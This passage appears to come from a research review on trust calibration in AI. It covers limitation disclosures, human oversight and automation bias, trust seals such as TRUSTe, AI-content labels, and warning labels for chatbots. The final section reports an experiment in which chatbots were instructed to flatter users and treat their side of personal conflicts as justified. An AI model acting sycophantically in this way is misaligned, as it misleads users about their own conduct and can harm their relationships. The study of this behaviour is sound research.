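Steyvers and colleagues tested systems that are now old, using questions chosen to include many that were difficult for the models, so the size of the gaps may be different for current systems. A more accurate system also gives users less practice at spotting errors, so although it makes fewer errors, users may miss a larger share of them.

### Telling people what a system cannot do

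Regulators often ask companies to disclose their systems' limitations. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested how well this works with 418 adults, a representative British sample without medical expertise. Each person assessed an AI system's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Every prediction came with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction.

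The researchers first divided participants into five groups. One saw no example predictions, one saw confident ones, one saw unconfident ones, and one saw both. The fifth also saw both, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion was the same. Participants then rated their trust in each prediction and its likely accuracy. The 10% who best estimated the system's accuracy earned a £1.50 bonus.

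Showing people confident rather than unconfident examples made no detectable difference. The group that learned about the limitation and the group that saw no examples differed in how closely their case-by-case ratings matched the system's performance, but only on three of six performance measures for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. On a general trust questionnaire, the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for people's existing tendency to trust AI and other background factors. Ventura and colleagues interpret the results as partial support for disclosing limitations.

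The researchers also conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than what they had been told. Which of five sets of 15 images people saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the system's performance, while the five kinds of introduction added about 3%. Part of that difference comes from how the researchers measured calibration. If everyone rated their trust at 70 regardless of what they saw, their ratings would match the system's performance exactly on a set where it scored 70% and be 20 points too high on a set where it scored 50%. The set would then explain all of the variation in the gap, even though the images had not affected anyone's trust. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in people's raw trust ratings.

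The participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but they had little to learn from because they did not find out which predictions were correct. The main analysis compared each person's average rating with the system's performance on the whole set, so it can show whether people resembled Ben but not whether they resembled Chloe. It also did not measure whether anyone would have acted on the advice.

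A warning about blurred photographs could help someone tell when to rely on a system if they can recognise a blurred photograph. Lee and See report that pilots who knew a flight-path display was only partly reliable divided their attention better between the display and the raw data, which they could check the display against. A general statement that a system sometimes fails does not help people tell when to rely on it, although it may lower trust that was too high.

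### The human overseer in law

Lawmakers often deal with AI errors by requiring a person to supervise the system. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design a high-risk system so that supervisors can understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Supervisors must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Organisations that use such systems must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

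A supervisor reduces errors only if they can tell wrong decisions from right ones well enough to fix more errors than they add. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and a supervisor corrects 60% of the wrong ones but also reverses 2% of the right ones. The supervisor removes 30 errors and adds 19, so 39 remain. If the supervisor reversed 4% of the right decisions, there would be 58 errors, compared with 50 without supervision.

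Supervising a system gets harder as the system improves. If only 10 decisions in 1,000 are wrong, the original supervisor, who improved a mediocre system, corrects 6 errors but adds about 20, raising the total from 10 to 24. A supervisor who approves every decision adds no errors, but only reassures the public.

*Automation bias* pushes supervisors towards approving everything. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. It can make people follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right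 and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among the most experienced readers, from 82% to 46%.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He argued that requiring human oversight therefore gives false assurance, because it makes a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. It also lets agencies and software companies shift the blame for errors to front-line staff. Parasuraman and Riley had already criticised managers who automate a job without considering human performance and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain.

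Green's objection applies especially to South Korea's rules for high-impact AI, because they largely exclude systems that leave the final decision to a person. If that person approves nearly everything, the exclusion removes the engineering duties without putting an effective check in their place. The objection applies less to the AI Act, which imposes accuracy and data requirements as well as oversight.

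### Evidence since Green's article

Research by the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre has since supported Green's position. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany received recommendations about whom to hire or lend to, some from an AI system that treated groups unfairly and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow both, so their supervision did not prevent the unfair treatment. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that supervisors need guidance on when to override the system. Better error detection alone would not solve this problem, because supervisors also need a reason to act on the errors they find.

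Other experiments suggest that automation bias is not universal. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three studies in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. But people can defer too much to both, and a supervisor who trusts a faulty algorithm as they would a colleague can still miss its errors.

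Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the calculation in which a supervisor makes a good system's results worse. Oversight may still be useful, because a hospital or benefits office may not know in advance which cases the AI will get wrong, and an average error rate is a poor guide to rare, severe failures.

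The most encouraging evidence comes from a real workplace, a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied how call workers there used a risk-scoring tool that showed some wrong scores because of a technical fault. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The workers also had information from the caller and official records, so they could notice when a score did not fit.

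### When oversight catches errors

Independent information is probably the most important condition. A recruiter who sees only a score of 34 out of 100 has nothing to compare it with, but one who also reads the application may notice that the software missed ten years of experience. Reading each application takes time, though, which reduces the savings that led the employer to buy the software.

Reliance also depends on how much time and attention people have. Lee and See report that people whose only job was to monitor an automated system detected almost all of its failures, whereas people with several other tasks missed many. Experiments with experienced pilots and with rare faults gave the same result. In another experiment, participants who took over the monitoring for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting later failures. Organisations could therefore schedule regular periods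 of manual work instead of relying on a reminder about automation bias.

Requiring people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice can also reduce overreliance, as it did in experiments cited by Ventura and colleagues. A radiologist who has already marked a shadow as suspicious has to explain to herself why the software's result differs from hers. The AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match could have a similar effect if the second person doesn't know what the first decided.

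Naming a supervisor doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it. The agency could get that evidence by planting known errors among real cases, as the chatbot researchers did, and correcting them before they affect anyone. If supervisors catch 15 of 50 planted errors, the agency can expect about 70% of similar mistakes to get through. It should also count how many correct decisions the supervisors reverse, since someone who rejects everything would catch all 50 errors.

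## Whether certificates and trust marks track quality

A job applicant or bank customer can't test an AI system the way an agency can, by planting errors among its own cases and counting how many its supervisors catch. They may have to rely on a *trust mark*, a seal or certificate shown to users as a sign that a product or company has met a standard. The mark helps them only if the products that carry it are better than those that don't. Most research on AI seals has instead examined whether people trust a product more when it has one.

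### Experiments in which seals raised trust

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) found across three experiments that a seal raised trust. In the first two, people imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides whom a company interviews. Some saw a seal for trustworthy AI and an explanation of it, while others saw neither. They then used seven-point scales to rate the system's competence, its goodwill and integrity, and their own intention to use such systems. The third experiment added university admissions and recommendations for music and television series.

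| Experiment and seal | Participants | Rise in perceived competence | Rise in perceived goodwill and integrity | Rise in intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, simple seal | 128, mostly in Germany | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Second, simple seal | 232, mostly in Germany | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| Second, seal listing seven requirements | The same 232 | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| Third, seal listing seven requirements | 846, mostly in the UK | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

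The simple seal had about twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, although the scenario and recruitment method were the same. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. In the third experiment, the seal worked about as well for music recommendations as for job applications.

Participants in the third experiment also rated a second system, which had no seal. Those who had seen a seal on the first system rated the second 0.29 points lower on competence than participants who had seen no seals, and were less willing to use it, though it was not described as any worse. A voluntary seal can therefore reduce trust in a company simply because the company did not apply for one.

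Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, had already tested a real seal, the Swiss Digital Trust Label. They asked 302 Swiss adults to choose one low-stakes use of AI, such as route planning, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis. Participants rated their trust in each system from 0 to 100, learned about the seal, and then rated the same systems again as if each had received the seal. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

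That survey had no control group that rated the systems twice without a seal, so part of the rise could come from people guessing what the researchers expected. The foundation behind the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, though the researchers say they designed and analysed the study independently.

### Experiments in which seals made little difference

*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in AI systems, though trust did rise among people who trusted the issuing institution. They may have extended their trust in the institution to the product, or they may have been more trusting of institutions and machines alike. Participants least understood seals for verification, which means mathematically proving that a system has a certain property, but they wanted verification most.

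Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest. Some had a human adviser. The others had an AI system with no assurance, with a certificate from TÜV (a German organisation known for inspecting cars), or with a formal proof that it followed clients' preferences.

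Average trust was 3.16 out of 5 without assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof, and the differences were not statistically significant. Average investments were about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000, in the same order, and also did not differ significantly. A test that compared the ranks of the amounts found no significant difference either, although the median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 without assurance. With about 130 people in each group and amounts that varied this widely, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of around €11,000 or more between two groups, so it could have missed a modest effect.

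The proof did make people feel they understood the adviser better. On a five-point scale, self-rated understanding averaged 3.30 with the proof and 2.95 without assurance.

OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified*, an AI vendor's summary of an experiment with 436 people, likewise reports that a seal had no effect on trust.

### Why the results differ

The experiments described seals to participants in very different ways. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, participants read that a specialised foundation had awarded the seal after a panel of experts checked the system. Systems without a seal were explicitly described as not having received one. Tausch and colleagues instead warned participants that the TÜV certificate "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Few real products carry statements like these. The wording used by de Almeida and colleagues makes a seal more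 persuasive than it would be on a shop's website, while the warning used by Tausch and colleagues makes it less persuasive.

People's initial trust may also matter. Tausch and colleagues describe a theory that seals raise trust only when it starts below a certain level. The Swiss survey fits this theory, since willingness to use AI rose from 36 to 64 for hiring but only from 75 to 80 for price comparison. The theory does not explain the robo-advisor result, because trust of about 3.1 out of 5 left plenty of room for an increase.

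The experiments' results are easier to reconcile if people respond to who checked a product and what the check covered, rather than to the picture of a seal. In that case, people would be right to trust MyJob more after reading that experts had approved it, and this higher trust would be overtrust only if the system did not deserve it.

### Seals on systems that fail

To find out whether a seal causes overtrust, researchers have to vary how well the system works. Neither De Almeida and colleagues nor Scharowski and colleagues did this. In the robo-advisor study, participants learned after investing that the adviser had gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year, and that result affected their trust far more than the certificates had. But the researchers had attributed the result partly to the market, so it was weak evidence of the adviser's quality.

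One experiment with 644 people apparently did vary reliability. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, another summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people who saw a certificate trusted the system more (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). Afterward, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been. Certificates on unreliable systems also made people more disappointed when the systems failed.

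The summary adds that certificates helped users of unreliable systems follow correct advice more often, but it does not report that they helped people reject wrong advice. Certificates, like the chatbot explanations that Kim and colleagues tested, may simply make people accept more advice of every kind.

If experience corrects the effect of a certificate, the danger is greatest where people can't gain that experience. Someone who uses a diagnostic tool once, or never learns whether its answer was right, has no chance to become vigilant again. Some of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed also worried that a seal without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

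### The website seal that more bad sites had

None of these experiments shows whether products with a seal are better than products without one. The clearest evidence on that comes from the early commercial web, where the privacy seal of TRUSTe, an American organisation, appeared on the sites of Microsoft and eBay. In 1999, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

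Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared sites with and without a privacy seal among about half a million of the most popular websites. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. Edelman made the same comparison for BBBOnline, a competing seal from the Better Business Bureau, a network that handles consumer complaints.

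| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnline privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a user's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. By these figures, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites (874 of 516,183) had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones (50 of 13,198). A user who knew this would have been more careful after seeing the seal.

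The result could be misleading if TRUSTe's members had more complicated websites, since a site with downloads and sign-up forms can fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with such features. The association between the seal and untrustworthiness weakened but remained statistically significant. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

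### How a seal attracts the wrong firms

*Adverse selection* occurs when worse firms, or firms with worse products, are the most likely to join a scheme. Suppose any website can buy a seal for $1,000 a year, and the seal brings in 100 extra customers. An honest shop earns $8 from each, or $800, so it doesn't buy the seal. A dishonest site that also sells its customers' email addresses to spammers earns $40 from each, or $4,000, so it buys the seal.

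Now suppose the certifier tests every applicant, catches nine in ten dishonest sites and keeps the fee whatever the result. Users come to trust the seal, which now brings in 200 extra customers. The honest shop would earn $1,600 from them, so it applies. The dishonest site would earn $8,000 if it passed, but with a one-in-ten chance of passing, it can expect only $800 on average. That is less than the fee, so the test deters dishonest sites like this one from applying at all.

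This protection disappears if only successful applicants pay. The dishonest site then risks nothing by applying, and its average gain is $700 (0.1 × ($8,000 − $1,000)). The certifier also misses out on the $1,000 fee every time it turns an applicant away, so it has a reason to make the test easier.

According to Edelman, TRUSTe earned a fee when it certified a site and nothing when it refused. Its checks relied heavily on sites' descriptions of their own practices and on complaints from users. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in ten years. Users had submitted 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and according to TRUSTe's published reports, none had led it to require a change in a member's practices.

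Edelman suggests that sites kept paying for such a seal because some users are slow to learn to ignore it and others never do. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies, and dubious sites that joined later could profit from the reputation those companies had given the seal. The membership lists fit this explanation. Judged by their later conduct, none of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006.

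### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It called SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and said it sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe's rules covered how sites disclosed and used personal information, but did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it to offer software that displayed unwanted advertising.

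The 12% rejection rate does not show whether TRUSTe's members are more trustworthy than the average website. Suppose every rejected applicant was untrustworthy. Of 100 applicants, 88 would pass, and if 5.4% of those were untrustworthy, about 5 bad sites would get the seal. TRUSTe would have caught 12 of about 17 bad applicants, but its members would still be worse than the average website because so many bad sites had applied.

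SiteAdvisor's criteria are harder to dismiss as irrelevant, because users probably took the seal to mean that a site was safe in general. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* includes among its examples a certified site that sent more than 320 emails a week to anyone who registered. TRUSTe pointed out that two of the four sites he had originally criticised were no longer members. Edelman replied that one had held the seal for at least 13 months and the other for at least 8, and that their practices had been bad all along.

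Carolyn Hodge, commenting on behalf of TRUSTe, offered a better defence, writing that Edelman's job was to weed out bad companies while TRUSTe's was to make companies change their practices. A scheme that attracts bad firms and improves them can reduce harm even if its members remain worse than average, just as a good hospital's patients are sicker than the general public. Edelman's comparison can't rule this out, because it did not measure how sites behaved before they joined. But a seal on a registration page leads users to compare the site with others, and it misled them about how the site compared.

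### A stricter rival and a broken promise

Of the 287 sites with BBBOnline's privacy seal, 3 were untrustworthy. At the overall rate, about 7 would have been, but chance alone would produce 3 or fewer around 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the seal marked better sites. Edelman writes that the seal's advantage also held among complicated sites, but the coefficient he published for them is negative, which would mean the opposite unless the minus sign is a misprint.

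BBBOnline also charged its members, up to $7,000 a year compared with TRUSTe's $7,999, so fees alone do not explain TRUSTe's poor result. BBBOnline examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. These checks took so long that a backlog formed, and BBBOnline had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the scheme to new applicants. The bureau's other seal, for reliability, had about 50,000 members. They received less scrutiny, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy.

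In 2014, the FTC charged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly review of members more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and had let members keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. The case supports Edelman's view that TRUSTe's checks were weak, but it does not confirm his numbers, because it concerned TRUSTe's broken promises rather than its members' conduct.

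Research on other seals and measures has reached similar conclusions. Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon compared the privacy policies of 200 sites in 2002 and found that certified sites allowed more invasive data collection. In 2014, Tom Van Goethem and colleagues studied security seals, whose issuers scan websites for weaknesses, and found that issuers had certified obviously insecure sites.

### Making a mark hard to earn and easy to lose

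A mark can track quality only if bad products have a real chance of failing. Certifiers could publish how many applicants fail and why, though a failure rate such as TRUSTe's 12% is hard to interpret without knowing how many bad products applied. They could also charge for the test instead of the certificate. In the approval model described earlier, a regulator's veto gives firms a reason to test their products, but a firm that expects to fail can choose not to apply for a voluntary seal.

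The best evidence on how payment affects audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. The new auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment.

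The public also prefers independent certifiers. In the Swiss survey, 86% of respondents wanted a government or non-governmental organisation to award AI seals, and 5% wanted a company to. An interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) wanted a central body, "such that not everyone is allowed to make up their own label".

AI products need repeat tests more than most because their makers keep changing them. If audits are yearly, a fault that appears at a random time will remain for six months on average, even if the audit always finds it. A certifier could also require a new test after any major update. The experts interviewed for a study that OwnYourAI summarises want certifiers to assess how well people and the system perform together, at least in fields such as medicine. Such an assessment would reveal products whose errors users tend to miss.

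Finally, a product that fails a later test must lose its mark, and users must be able to find out. TRUSTe's list of members wrongly included one company for at least 17 months. A public register would help if the certifier kept it accurate and each seal linked to its entry. Edelman also proposed that certifiers publish complaints and pay damages for their most careless decisions. TRUSTe's terms of use, by contrast, forbade users to rely on its certifications.

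### Two current schemes

The Digital Trust Label, as Scharowski and colleagues described it in 2023, has some of these features. Outside auditors check a digital service against 35 criteria, and a separate committee reviews their report. The label lasts three years, with two more audits in that time. The company has to fix any faults the auditors find before it gets the label. Like TRUSTe's approach, this can improve a product, but it also means a persistent applicant may eventually pass.

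A larger gap is that the label may not require accurate answers. Its criteria concern security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and "reliability" includes keeping the service running. A secure chatbot that is always available but often wrong could meet such criteria. One interviewee wanted the label to require that an AI system had been right 99% of the time, not 80%. The wording also causes confusion. Only 2 of the 12 interviewees thought "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected.

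Companies can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 that covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assesses risks and assigns responsibility. The standard sets no maximum error rate for any product, so a well-managed company can hold the certificate while one of its systems performs poorly. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly audits, and national accreditation bodies supervise many of the certifiers. But the company usually chooses and pays its certifier, as the Gujarati factories did.

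Anyone with access to enough AI products could repeat Edelman's comparison by giving certified and uncertified systems the same tasks and counting their errors. If certified and uncertified hiring tools both wrongly rejected 2% of applicants, neither applicants nor employers would have reason to expect fewer mistakes from a certified tool.

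## What labels and warnings on AI do to belief

A disclosure label shows only that AI is in use or that AI made the content. Unlike a certificate, it carries no information about quality, but people still use it to decide what to believe.

### Two jobs for one label

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *process* labels, which tell people how someone made an image or a text, from *harm* labels, which warn that it may mislead. The two belong on different content. A process label fits a charity's AI-made illustration of a real flood, which isn't misleading. A genuine photograph of an old flood calls for a harm label if its caption dates it to last week, even though AI didn't make it.

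The two labels also need different tests of success. A process label works if people know where an image came from, even if they still believe and share the post, but a harm label has failed if they still believe and share it.

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 44th percentile of those who saw no label. "False" lowered belief by 0.23 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. These two labels also made people less willing to share or like the post, but "AI-Generated" had no detectable effect on either.

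Participants found the "AI-Generated" label the most helpful for understanding how the image was made, but it was a weak warning. They also said it helped them somewhat to judge whether the content was true, which the label does not indicate. This mistake did no harm in these experiments because every image was misleading, so more doubt was always an improvement. Researchers have to label true content too if they want to find out whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones.

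### Doubt about true content

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on how labelling AI-generated images affects belief in the claims they accompany. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, led the survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Participants judged the claims in 24 posts that looked like news. Half the claims were true and half false, and half of each kind came with an AI-generated image and half with a human-made one. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw a label on every AI-generated image, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

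The researchers considered three ways in which people might react. Labels could make them examine every post more carefully, or only the posts with labels, or they could simply treat a label as a sign that the claim was false. The results fitted the last of these best:

| Post | Correct judgements when the feed had labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | More |
| True claim, AI-generated image | Fewer |
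| False claim, human-made image | Fewer |
| True claim, human-made image | No detectable change |

The improvement was small. People rejected false claims with AI-generated images 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% of the time without one. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Given one true and one false claim at random, they would pick the true one about 61% of the time, compared with 63% for the control group. That decline barely reached statistical significance, so the pattern in the table is more reliable.

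Half the claims with AI-generated images in the study were true, so a label gave no reason to doubt a claim, and disbelieving a true one because of its label was undertrust. On a real platform, some suspicion is reasonable if most posts with realistic AI images make false claims. The researchers found so few true posts with AI-generated images that they had to create true ones by rewriting the captions of false posts.

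*Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026), CISPA's own article about the survey, quotes Höltervennhoff as saying that people become "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate". The survey supports only the second half of that, because people who saw labels were no more inclined overall to call claims false. They became more suspicious of some posts and less of others.

Labelling text as AI-generated can make readers trust accurate text too little and false text too much. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang asked 433 people in China in 2024 to rate the credibility of eight posts about food safety and disease prevention on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 had written all of them, four from accurate articles and four from rumours that scientists had debunked. A red notice that the text was AI-generated appeared on posts at random. It lowered the ratings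 of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised those of the false ones.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more credible, but also as cold, which makes a careful explanation less credible. A simpler possibility is that the notice only made readers less sure of their own judgement. Because the researchers had chosen accurate posts that people already found credible and false ones that they mostly didn't, this would move both sets of ratings towards the middle of the scale. Either way, readers would be worse at telling true posts from false ones.

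The rise in belief in false posts conflicts with the CISPA survey, where labels made people reject more of the false claims that came with AI-generated images. The two studies differ in country and medium, and the Chinese study used only four false posts, so the rise should be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it. In both studies, labels reduced belief in true content.

The most representative evidence comes from *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). In mid-2024, 3,861 British adults recruited from randomly selected addresses read an article about universal basic income on a page that looked like BBC News. For about half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The statement lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points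 on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general concern about online misinformation.

Whether the lower accuracy rating was undertrust depends on how accurate the article was. One version presented both sides, while the other deserved some doubt because it promised that people would no longer have to choose between heating and eating. The label reduced perceived accuracy by about the same amount in both versions, so it did not make readers more critical of the one they had more reason to doubt.

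The label did less damage among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, though the researchers had expected it to do more. Their figures imply a loss of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Part of the distrust may therefore have come from unfamiliarity with AI, and that part may have shrunk since 2024 as more people have used it.

### Trust in content without a label

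The CISPA survey's most worrying result is that people were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images when other posts in the feed had AI labels. An AI label would never cover posts with human-made images, and nobody had checked their claims, so the increase in belief was overtrust.

In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines and found that people believed the remaining headlines more. They called this the *implied truth effect*, because readers seem to assume that an item without a warning has passed a check. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. The same paper describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Saying that AI had written a profile lowered trust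 in it only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles. People seem to interpret a label, or its absence, by comparing the item with those around it.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, however, tested AI labels on news headlines and saw no effect on unlabeled headlines.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested for this effect with images. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with AI-generated or AI-altered images and six with news photographs, and asked whether each event had really happened. A control group saw no labels. For the other two groups, three of the six AI images were labeled, as "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Both labels lowered perceived authenticity by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perceived authenticity was 0.019 higher for the images without labels, a change about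 a fifth as large.

That gain is weaker evidence of overtrust than it looks. Belief in real photographs rose by 0.024, but believing a real photograph is not a mistake. Belief in unlabelled AI images rose by only 0.011, which could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to show whether labelling some fakes makes people believe the unlabelled ones. The CISPA survey is better evidence because the claims people believed more were false.

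People can rely on a labelling system without trusting it. In the CISPA survey, 72% of those who saw faulty labels and 67% of those whose labels were all correct thought that some AI-generated images lacked a label, but both groups still used the labels.

### A feed of 100 false items

Whether labelling only some false items helps depends on how many are labelled. In a hypothetical feed, 1,000 readers see each of 100 false items. The platform labels 60, which lowers the share of readers who believe each labelled item by 10 percentage points but raises it by 10 points for each of the other 40. The labels prevent 6,000 false beliefs and create 4,000, a net reduction of 2,000 across 100,000 readings, so average belief falls by only 2 points.

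If a share *c* of false items has a label, each labelled item loses *d* points of belief and each unlabelled one gains *g*, the average change is:

change in belief = (1 − *c*) × *g* − *c* × *d*

Labels make matters worse overall when *c* is below *g* / (*g* + *d*). With equal effects, the net effect reverses at 50% coverage. The ratio that Pawelczyk and colleagues measured is more favourable, because it puts the reversal at about 17%:

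| Share of false items with a label | Change if unlabelled items gain 10 points | Change if unlabelled items gain 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −10 | −10 |
| 60% | −2 | −5.2 |
| 50% | 0 | −4 |
| 33% | +3.4 | −2 |
| 10% | +8 | +0.8 |

The gain is fixed in the formula, but it probably depends on coverage. If labels are very rare, readers may not know that the platform uses them, so a missing label would mean nothing to them. The bottom row may therefore be too pessimistic.

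For an audit in August and September 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and examined 500 of them by hand. Of the deepfakes they identified, 43 came from searches for words such as "flood" and "war", and the platforms had labelled 14 of those (33%). With so few cases, the true rate for such searches could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes, and if platforms miss them too, label coverage would be lower.

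At 33% coverage, labels would help slightly if unlabelled items gain 2 points and do harm if they gain 10. But that 33% is the share of deepfakes labelled, and the share of all false content labelled is lower. If half the false items in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels a third of those, only about 17 false items in 100 have a label. At the measured ratio, the benefit disappears at almost exactly that level. Better detection of AI images would help, but the old flood photograph with the new caption would still have no label.

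The effect of labels depends on how many people see each item as well as on the number of items. In the original feed, if each unlabelled item had 1,500 readers instead of 1,000, labels would create 6,000 false beliefs and prevent 6,000. Someone trying to deceive a large audience has a reason to remove the marks that platforms look for, so the items that escape labelling may include some of the most widely seen.

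### Lower trust and similar influence

Labeling a chatbot effectively is harder than labeling a picture, because users are in a conversation with the thing the label warns about. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. In this preregistered experiment, 2,610 people described a real conflict with another person to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Everyone outside the control group saw a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest banner stated only that the chatbot was AI. A stronger one added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

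The mildest banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two stronger ones lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people found it less objective and were less likely to want to use it again. But none of the banners reliably changed how right people thought they were, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels may offer "a false sense of protection".

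The evidence for "no influence" is uneven, though. The researchers decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 standard deviations would not matter. For the strongest warning, the results rule out an increase that large in people's willingness to repair the conflict, but not a decrease that large in their belief that they were in the right. That belief fell by an estimated 0.09 and could have fallen by as much as 0.20. Trust in the chatbot's performance fell by a similar amount, 0.11, which was significant. It is clearer that both effects were small.

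This may be because people felt just as understood and validated with a warning as without one. A user can decide that a chatbot is biased and still feel better about what it said. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who knew it was insincere.

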